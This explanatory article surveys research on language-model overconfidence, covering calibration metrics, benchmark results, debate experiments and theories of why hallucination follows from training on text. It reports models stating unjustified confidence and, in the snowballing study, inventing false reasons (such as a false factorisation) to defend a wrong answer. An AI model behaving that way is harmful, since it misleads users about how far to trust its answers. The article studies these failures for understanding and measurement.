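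Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, defends the pessimistic view with a different measurement, which follows a model through a long response. At each token it compares the probability $p_M$ from the model with the probability $p_O$ from a stronger one:

$$\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$$

As the model grew, the gap at the start of a response shrank by up to 7 times. The deterioration within a response, where one fabrication leads to another, grew by up to 39 times. The average of $\delta^2$ splits into two parts, the square of the average disagreement and the variance around it:

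$$E[\delta^2] = \left(E[\delta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

Only the first part of the error includes the model's uncertainty about the next token. The second part grew from 31% of the total at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. If this is right, a growing share of the error isn't reflected in the model's uncertainty as models get larger.

However, the figures of 7 and 39 are ratios, and a small problem that grows by a factor of 39 can still be smaller than a large one that shrinks by a factor of 7. The standard of comparison is itself a language model, so if both models have learned the same myth, $\delta$ will be close to zero even though both are wrong.

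## How overconfidence is measured

To measure overconfidence, a researcher needs to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Checking answers is fairly easy on a test with an answer key, but confidence is harder to measure because researchers can get several different figures from the same model for the same answer.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

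The most direct source is the model's own probabilities. If a question has options A to D and the model puts 85% on the token "B", its confidence in B is 85%. For a longer answer, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 90%, multiplying them gives the whole answer a probability of about 35%. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root, which gives 90% here. Neither number is quite the probability that the answer is true. The product is lower when the same fact can be worded in other good ways, and the corrected figure is an average over all the tokens, including words like "the" that don't affect whether the answer is true.

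Sampling many answers avoids some of the trouble with wording, because the researcher can count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Semantic calibration is the calibration of confidence measured this way. Sampling measures consistency, so a model that has thoroughly learned a popular myth will appear almost certain of it. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so almost every answer would look certain.

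The confidence a model states when asked is generated text. It may reflect some internal sign of uncertainty, or it may be the number people tend to give in similar contexts. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, regards stated confidence as the true test of whether a model can judge its own knowledge, because with the other methods an outside observer infers the uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that stated confidence also matters in practice, because users see only the text and rely on what it conveys about confidence.

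Models also convey confidence without giving a number. They use words like "probably", they keep or change an answer when someone challenges it, and they sometimes decline to answer. These signs are hard to score. If one researcher counts "probably" as 60% and another counts it as 80%, their estimates of overconfidence from the same replies can differ by 20 percentage points. Declining to answer may indicate low confidence, but it doesn't show how low.

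*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) tried several of these methods on the same models. On 250 questions about whether an argument was valid, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave a confidence score of 100 for every answer, although only about two-thirds of their answers were right. On 187 questions about causes, GPT-4 Turbo gave scores of 95 or more for 78% of its answers. But when asked for fair betting odds on those answers, it never offered better than even odds, which would mean a confidence of 50% or less. It may have misunderstood the word "odds", since the three models in the study used it in different ways. When told to think again about the validity questions, the original GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers and GPT-4o changed 18%, though the two were about equally accurate.

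Stated confidence can also leave out information that the token probabilities contain. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. The models' stated confidence was above 80% whether they were right or wrong, and it came in multiples of five. Their token probabilities were also high, but were above 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several options. So to interpret a claim that a model is overconfident, readers need to know how its confidence was measured.

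### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | +20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | −5 points |

The model gets 64 questions right, so its accuracy is 64%. Its average confidence is 76%, and it is overconfident by 12 points.

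A reliability diagram plots the same results, with confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 90% and 70% are below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the point for 50% is slightly above it.

The usual summary of such a diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, called bins, and averages the size of the gap in each bin, with larger bins counting for more:

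$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins and $N$ answers. Bin $m$ contains $n_m$ answers, with an average confidence of $\text{conf}_m$ and a share $\text{acc}_m$ that are right. For the invented model,

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

This is more than the 12 points of overconfidence because ECE counts the size of each gap regardless of its direction. The underconfidence at 50% adds to the total instead of cancelling some of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE alone therefore can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

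Some benchmarks report a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2} = \sqrt{0.0235} \approx 0.15$$

Squaring gives large gaps more influence, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

The Brier score from the forecasting studies is calculated without bins. Here it is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

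At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so the 35 right and 15 wrong answers add up to 12.5. The answers at 70% add 7.5 and those at 50% add 5, for a total of 25, or 0.25 per question. By this measure, the confidence figures were no better than stating 50% every time, which also gives 0.25.

### Telling good answers from bad

Now suppose the model gives the same 100 answers but states 64% confidence in each. Its ECE is zero, since 64% of the answers are right, and its Brier score improves slightly to 0.23. But like the forecaster who says 30% every day, the model doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

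The Brier score can be split into parts that show what went wrong. When every answer in a bin has the same confidence,

$$\text{Brier} = (\text{RMS error})^2 + a(1-a) - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m - a)^2$$

where $a$ is the overall accuracy. For the original model, this is $0.0235 + 0.2304 - 0.0039 = 0.25$. The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The second depends only on how many answers were right. The last is a credit for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy, and here it is tiny, because the model's "90%" answers were right only slightly more often than its others. If the model had stated 70%, 60% and 55% for the three groups, it would have removed the first term and kept the credit, for a score of about 0.227.

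A separate measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only sorting. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The invented model scores 0.57, and the version that always states 64% scores 0.5. Subtracting 20 points from each of the invented model's original confidence figures would change its calibration a great deal but leave its AUROC at 0.57.

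Sorting also determines how much a model gains by abstaining. If the invented model answered only when it was 90% confident, it would answer half the questions and get 70% of those right, compared with 64% when it answers them all. A model that sorted better could gain far more by declining the same number of questions.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Calibration depends partly on how difficult the questions are. A model whose stated confidence is always 80% is underconfident by 15 points on an easy test where it gets 95% right, but overconfident by 30 points on a hard test where it gets 50% right.

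Real models show a milder version of this. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any general tendency to overstate confidence, because confidence that responds only partly to difficulty will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones.

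Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that their guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability that each guess falls within the range, so the test needs no human grader. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, the five reasoning models were nearly calibrated, with 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy. The six ordinary chat models had 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. The two groups guessed about equally well, so nearly all the difference in calibration came from their confidence.

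Selecting questions that models fail on inflates measured overconfidence more than selecting hard ones does. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the full set. On a test made up of the 200 questions it got wrong, the model would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy, so it would appear overconfident by 80 percentage points.

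Humanity's Last Exam, a test with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, was built in a similar way. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers considered exact-answer questions only if several leading models had failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and human experts then reviewed them. When the test came out, models scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80%. Scale AI calls this strong evidence of confabulation in all the models it measured. It is certainly evidence that they stated high confidence in wrong answers, but the filter had removed many of the questions on which similar confidence would have been justified.

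The filtering has less effect on models that weren't used for it, because they will correctly answer some of the questions that the filtering models got wrong. It probably still affects them somewhat, since models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes. The test is still useful for comparing models on difficult questions, and a model that recognised how hard they were would lower its confidence. But calibration error on this exam is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks about a recipe or a train ticket.

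### Bins, prompts and graders

The same set of answers can have a different ECE if the bins change. In the 100-question example, putting the answers at 50% and 70% into a single bin lowers the ECE from 0.14 to 0.12, because the underconfidence in one group cancels part of the overconfidence in the other. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and added an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence, to separate them from answers at 92% or 95%.

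With few answers in each bin, however, ECE tends to overstate a model's miscalibration, because it counts luck in either direction as error. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 20 questions with 50% confidence, it should get ten right on average, but luck will usually move the result up or down. The average gap between its accuracy and its confidence is about nine percentage points, more than the five-point gap at 50% in the example.

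The prompt can matter much more. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked GPT-4o the same expert-level chemistry questions in several ways. Its ECE was 48.5% when it gave an answer and its confidence together, 57.0% when they combined its stated confidence with agreement among three samples, and 16.1% when they showed it ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer, before it answered any. Accuracy varied much less, from 29% to 39% across the methods.

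The last method gives a single estimate for ten questions, so a user can't tell which of the ten answers to doubt. It also made calibration worse on some easy questions. For Llama 3 70B on college biology, where accuracy was 90% either way, the ECE rose from 1.4% to 17.1%. Xu and colleagues also found that models stated higher confidence when asked to answer as an expert than as a layman, though their accuracy was similar. At least part of the stated confidence therefore comes from the role the model is playing.

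Mistakes in grading can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence, but one in ten of the test's official answers is wrong, some of its correct answers will be marked wrong. Its measured accuracy falls to about 81%, and it appears overconfident by nine points. This is a concern for Humanity's Last Exam. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's team partly replicated the finding. Scale AI also uses a language model, o3-mini, to decide whether a reply matches the official answer, and warns that a different judge could give slightly different results.

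### Chatbots and people

People are often overconfident too, so a model's overconfidence is easier to interpret when compared with people's on the same task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in five studies, using the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini) and, in the last two studies, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The tasks were predicting American football games, predicting Oscar winners, identifying quick sketches, and answering two sets of trivia questions that would be hard or impossible to look up.

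Oppenheimer, one of the authors, had a personal reason to be interested. In the Psychonomic Society podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs*, he recalls asking ChatGPT which publications had a better than 30% chance of accepting an opinion piece he had written. He followed its advice, but the acceptance rate was closer to 5%.

The studies measured two things that correspond roughly to calibration and sorting. Participants estimated how many questions they would get right in total, which the researchers compared with the actual number. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers used to calculate an AUROC. The Oscar predictions show why both measures are necessary. Over 15 attempts at predicting nine categories, Gemini got an average of 6.13 right and estimated 6.13, so on average it was perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC was only 0.58, the same as for people.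 ChatGPT slightly overestimated its total but was much better at telling which of its predictions would come true, with an AUROC of 0.75.

In the sketching study, participants estimated their scores before and after the task, with no feedback on the 20 scored sketches. On average, people predicted they would identify 13.1, identified 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT did about as well, identifying 12.5, but its estimate rose from 13.2 before the task to 16.1 after it. Gemini predicted 10.0, identified 0.9, and then estimated 14.4. Its low score is less surprising than its later estimate, because image recognition was a fairly new ability for chatbots in 2024.

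A trivia study used 22 questions about whether a number, such as how many baseball players had hit exactly one home run that season, was higher or lower than a given figure. Guessing would give 11 right answers on average. The table shows the average number of right answers.

| Participant | Estimate beforehand | Right answers | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
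| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

People ended up so discouraged that they estimated their score as below chance. Claude Sonnet, which performed best, was also underconfident. The other three models were overconfident before and after.

Across five studies, Cash and colleagues compared chatbots with people 24 times on how close their estimated totals were to the real ones. The chatbots were closer in 13 comparisons, about the same in four and further away in seven. At sorting right answers from wrong ones, they were better in 10 of 28 comparisons, about the same in 14 and worse in four. So the chatbots weren't clearly worse than people at judging their own answers, although they were more consistently overconfident in estimates made after answering.

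Some chatbots' estimates improved after they had done a task. Claude Haiku's improved in both trivia studies and Claude Sonnet's in one, while people's estimates got significantly better only in the sketching study. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards, but these results make that less clear. A chatbot asked the same questions a hundred times also tends to give similar replies, so this is not like asking a hundred people. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are more useful as an example of how to compare chatbots with people than as a guide to current chatbots.

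### Debates that both sides expect to win

A debate lets researchers detect overconfidence without an answer key. If every debate has two debaters and one winner, half of all debaters win, so the average confidence of calibrated debaters must be 50%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested ten models from late 2024 and early 2025 this way. The models debated policy questions in opening, rebuttal and closing speeches, and after each speech they privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

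In 60 debates between different models, the models' average estimate of their chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case. By the end it had risen to 83.3%. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%. Prasad and Nguyen compare the opening figure with the 65% average in a study of college debaters. The students' estimates varied much more, so some of them must have expected to lose.

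Prasad and Nguyen call such pairs of claims logically impossible, which is a little too strong for a single debate. Each side gave its final estimate before reading the other's closing speech, and two reasonable forecasters with different information can both expect to win. But over many debates, calibrated debaters should expect to lose about as often as they expect to win, so missing information can't explain an average estimate of 83%.

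The researchers then had models debate copies of themselves, which removes any real difference in skill. They told each model that its opponent was equally capable, but average confidence still started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When they told the models that the chance of winning was 50%, confidence started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%. Across all 240 self-debates, including a version in which the debaters could see each other's estimates, 32.5% ended with both sides above 75%, about half the figure for debates between different models.

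The effect of a single sentence in the prompt suggests that much of the overconfidence came from how the models interpreted their situation. A model told to argue one side may stay in that role when it estimates its chances, even in private. The result is good evidence that models judge their own arguments poorly, but much weaker evidence about their confidence in facts.

### Scores for recent models

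AI companies publish little about the calibration of their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports or model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these documents includes calibration results, though all of them give results on dozens of tests. The review was a quick illustration, and they say they may have missed isolated cases.

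Humanity's Last Exam is an exception among major benchmarks because its owners publish a calibration error next to each accuracy score. The Wikipedia article gives Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026. The RMS calibration error is computed from the confidence that models state. The last column is 100% minus accuracy, roughly the error a model would get if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

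| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

The first three models have similar calibration errors, but they differ in the last column. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is only about four points lower than if it had claimed complete certainty every time. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, the difference is about 20 points, so they must have expressed substantial doubt about many of their answers.

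Calibration errors of around 50% are much lower than the 80% or more that Scale AI found when the exam came out. But a model's calibration error can fall without the model getting better at judging its own answers. If it always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, its calibration error falls from 80% to 45%. Calibration error also hasn't fallen steadily over time. In Scale AI's results from August 2025, one model with 20% accuracy already had a calibration error of 34%, lower than any in the table.

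Stronger models have come out since February. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam, a record at the time, despite refusing to answer 9% of the questions. An accuracy score doesn't measure how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

Measuring abstention requires counting right answers, wrong answers and declined questions separately. OpenAI published these figures in 2025 for SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues used a measure that takes the questions a model didn't get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.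 That share is 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

A model may refuse a question for reasons other than doubt. Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions because of Anthropic's safety policies on dangerous subjects. When Vals AI tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. The combined score was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered more than a third of the whole test. A benchmark that treated those refusals as "I don't know" would wrongly credit Fable 5 with recognising the limits of its knowledge.

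## The case that overconfidence follows from learning from text

Most of the chatbots in these tests claimed more confidence than their answers justified, and they could have learned to do this from text in several ways. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that predicts text well has to guess at them. A model also builds on its own guesses as if someone who knew the answer had written them. And people mostly write about things they think they know, so a model learns from writers who usually sound certain and rarely admit ignorance.

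### Facts with no pattern

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) asked how often a model would state falsehoods if everything in its training text were true. They considered facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Birthdays are similar, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help you work out the next person's.

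The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Fifty famous people account for 800 of the mentions, and another 200 people get one each. If we remove a mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. The chance is roughly the same for the next mention someone writes, so about 20% of future mentions will be of birthdays that are not in the text.

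A model that matches the text will therefore spend about 20% of its birthday statements on birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of those statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

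where $n$ is the number of facts in the training text, counting repeats, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of them that appear exactly once. It is easy to misread this as a claim that models get those facts wrong. A model with a perfect memory would know all 200 of the people with one mention. Their number matters because it estimates how much is missing altogether.

The bound assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, and that false possibilities vastly outnumber facts. Lunches easily satisfy the second condition. Birthdays don't, because the third term is 300/364, or 82%, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from. A later version of the theorem fixes this.

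Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem gives no reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear many times in the training text, or about facts that follow rules, such as sums. Chatbots became notorious for inventing books and articles, but most real publications appear in several catalogues and reference lists, so a well-trained model could in principle have learned them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent publications because their capacity is limited and they have to store many other things.

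### The "Is it valid?" test

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing the task of writing valid text with that of deciding whether a given text is valid. They call the second task the "Is-It-Valid" problem.

Divide all plausible strings into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Half of the test items come from $V$, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from $E$. Any language model can take this test if we count a string as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of items it misclassifies, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, then limits how well it can write:

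$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong. Let $A$ be the set of strings above the threshold. The miscalibration term $\delta$ is the difference between the probability the model gives to $A$ and the probability of $A$ under the training distribution.

The proof only requires counting the classifier's mistakes. It can reject a valid string that is outside $A$, or accept an error that is inside $A$, and each half of the test carries half the weight, so

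$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{outside } A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

where $p$ is the training distribution. Start with the second term. The model gives every error inside $A$ a probability above $1/|E|$, so it writes such errors at least that often. As for the first term, the model's own probability outside $A$ differs from $p$'s by $\delta$. Valid strings can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, because there are at most $|V|$ of them with at most $1/|E|$ each. Errors must account for the rest. Adding the two gives the bound.

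With birthdays, the calculation runs person by person. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the birthday in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore fails on the valid half of the items about these people, which is 10% of the whole test. The bound is

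$$2 \times 10\% - \frac{2}{364} - 0 \approx 19.5\%$$

and the model's actual error rate is $20\% \times 364/365$, or 19.95%.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of them wrong. They also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate is barely above this minimum, so nobody could prove a much higher one.

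The newer bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Before neural networks became standard, many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong half the time, however much text it is trained on. In a modern example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted one. A better way of doing the task would probably have helped V3 more than additional text about spelling.

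### Errors without overconfidence

None of this shows that a model will be overconfident. In the birthday example, the model gives each possible date a probability of 0.27%, and each date is right 0.27% of the time, so its probabilities are well calibrated. Only the wording of the reply overstates its certainty, as with the guesses at Kalai's own birthday.

In these theorems, "calibrated" means matching the training text rather than the truth. Imagine a second model that knows the same 80% of birthdays and says "I don't know" about the rest, so it never makes a mistake. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts 20% of its probability on replies that never occur in the text. That makes $\delta$ equal to 20 percentage points, and the bound falls below zero. The definition therefore counts this model as miscalibrated, though most people would say it judges its own knowledge perfectly.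 In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala describes calibration in this sense as a weak form of accuracy, since even a very coarse copy of the training distribution has it.

The theorem therefore implies that a model can avoid these errors only by departing from the text. Pretraining discourages such departures because they raise the cross-entropy loss. This supports the case that overconfidence follows from learning from text, but the case also requires that writers seldom admit ignorance where the model is ignorant. Kalai and Vempala touch on this with a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists. The model could break off and admit that it has no idea, but that would be unlikely if its training text contains no such retractions.

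Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate was lower than the share of one-off facts because miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows for.

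They then fine-tuned small neural models on invented biographies and deliberately made them overconfident. Near the end of training, they showed one model, T5-small, 5% of the biographies ten times. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, probably because it wrote the repeated biographies more often and unfamiliar ones less often. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

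These are old, tiny models and the facts are artificial. But the T5 result is a useful counterexample to the idea that hallucination and overconfidence are the same problem, because when the researchers increased one, the other went down.

### Saying something new

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that even if departing from the text can prevent errors, giving up calibration is not enough by itself. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that was not in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. In the case of birthdays, this is because a date for someone absent from the training data is wrong 364 times out of 365, whether the model gave that date a probability of 1% or 99%.

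Das and Srivastava's bound also doesn't weaken as the training text grows, unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's. A model trained on more text may invent fewer birthdays, but the ones it invents will be no more accurate.

The only safe models in this setting are those that stick to what they have read or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe related proofs, by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, about a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering everything valid. For example, someone who has seen the numbers 8, 16 and 40, and knows that they come from the multiples of 2, of 4 or of 8, can keep producing multiples of 8 without a mistake, because those are in all three sets. But if the true set is the multiples of 2, they will miss valid numbers such as 6, which they can't include without risking a mistake.

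For chatbots, the size of this risk depends on the subject. Das and Srivastava assume, as Kalai and Vempala do, that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely than another. This assumption is about right for birthdays, but it is quite wrong for planets. For example, Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was an unseen statement, and the recorded positions of Uranus made it far more likely than the alternatives. A model that can use such evidence, or check its own proofs, can say new things without being wrong nearly every time.

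### When a model reads its own words

The statistical argument explains guesses, but not why a model would stand by a guess after making it. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposes an explanation in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. (Autoregressive means that the model writes each token on the basis of the tokens before it, including its own.)

The post describes a document in which a Princeton physics professor mentions in passing that a certain method is the state of the art in a field the reader has never heard of. The reader can infer that the professor will keep treating the method as the best one, without suddenly learning from Wikipedia that it is out of date, and that it probably is the best one. A model in pretraining is constantly in this position. The unfamiliar claims it sees come from people who know things it doesn't, so it learns to treat each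 claim as new information about the world and to predict the rest of the document accordingly.

When the model writes, the unfamiliar claims are its own inventions, but it goes on using them in the same way. Suppose a model has to write about an obscure architect. It gives a probability of 30% to Leeds as her birthplace and spreads the rest over other towns. Suppose also that when a human author writes that someone was born in Leeds, this is true 95% of the time. Then

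$$P(\text{Leeds} \mid \text{an author wrote "Leeds"}) = 0.95$$

$$P(\text{Leeds} \mid \text{the model drew "Leeds"}) = 0.30$$

The model learned the first number from human text and applies it to the second situation. Once it has written "Leeds", it will confidently add a Leeds school and a Leeds apprenticeship. If someone then asks how sure it is, it may well answer 95%. That answer is overconfident by 65 percentage points, even though both probabilities it learned were correct for documents written by people.

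Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one word at a time is no reason for a model to hallucinate, because any probabilities over whole documents can also be written as probabilities for the next word. This seems to conflict with the argument above, but both can be right because they concern different measures of confidence. If the model writes the article from scratch 100 times, Leeds will appear in about 30 of the versions, so its confidence measured by sampling is a well-calibrated 30%. The overconfidence appears only within a single article, after the model has committed to an answer.

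A base model can't avoid this by taking into account who wrote the text, because it computes its probabilities from the tokens in its context. The same text gives the same predictions whether a professor or the model wrote it. It is still unclear how much a typical claim changes the model's later confidence, and whether further training teaches it to discount its own claims.

Post-training could also make overconfidence worse. According to nostalgebraist, it amounts to a subtler version of a prompt that says "You are a highly capable expert". Experts' claims deserve the most trust, so a model in that role has the most reason to build on what it has just written. Experts also rarely interrupt themselves to say that they were wrong. nostalgebraist adds that a human trainer needs to know the truth to write a good example answer, but writing a good "I don't know" is harder because the trainer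 also has to know what the model knows.

One reader objected that the professor in the example may work on the method and so have good reason to promote it. The post's author conceded this, but the argument still holds. A good model would learn how much to discount human boasts, but that discount would be far too small for a birthplace the model had guessed at random.

The part of the argument about experts attributes overconfidence to later training as much as to text, so it only half supports the view that text is responsible. The part about unfamiliar claims depends only on pretraining.

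### Errors that compound

The post reports no experiments, but several results bear on its argument. In the chemistry test by Xu, Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o was much better calibrated when it estimated its score before answering than when it gave its confidence with each answer. In the sketching study by Cash and colleagues, Gemini raised its estimate of its score after identifying almost nothing. We would expect both results if a model's own answers raise its confidence, but neither study tests this cleanly. The chemistry test, for example, also changed the number of questions given at a time from one to ten.

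*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), by Muru Zhang and colleagues, reports a more direct test. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is a prime number (it is). The models usually gave the answer first and the reasons afterwards. When the answer was wrong, they gave false reasons to support it, for example that 9677 is 13 times 745. When the researchers presented these false claims as separate questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

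So in most of these cases the models could do the arithmetic, but went wrong because they had already committed to an answer. That fits nostalgebraist's account well. It also fits a simpler one, in which models have learned that a document that begins with "No" goes on to defend that answer. Both habits could come from text, though the tested models had also been post-trained, which could have strengthened them.

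A long answer can go wrong even if its errors don't snowball. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that all are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Showing that errors compound requires showing that mistakes become more likely after an earlier one, as happened with the false factors. Chakrabarti's measurements of long responses also suggest that errors compound, but they compare models with each other, not with the truth.

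In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a model learns to continue text written by people but then has to continue its own, so a small error can lead it into situations that training never covered. They proposed mixing some of the model's own words into training. Tianxing He and colleagues (2021) reported more reassuring results. When they gave language models damaged openings, the quality of the text that followed largely recovered. But recovering a normal style is much easier than recovering the truth, so a paragraph about the architect's school in Leeds can be well written and still false.

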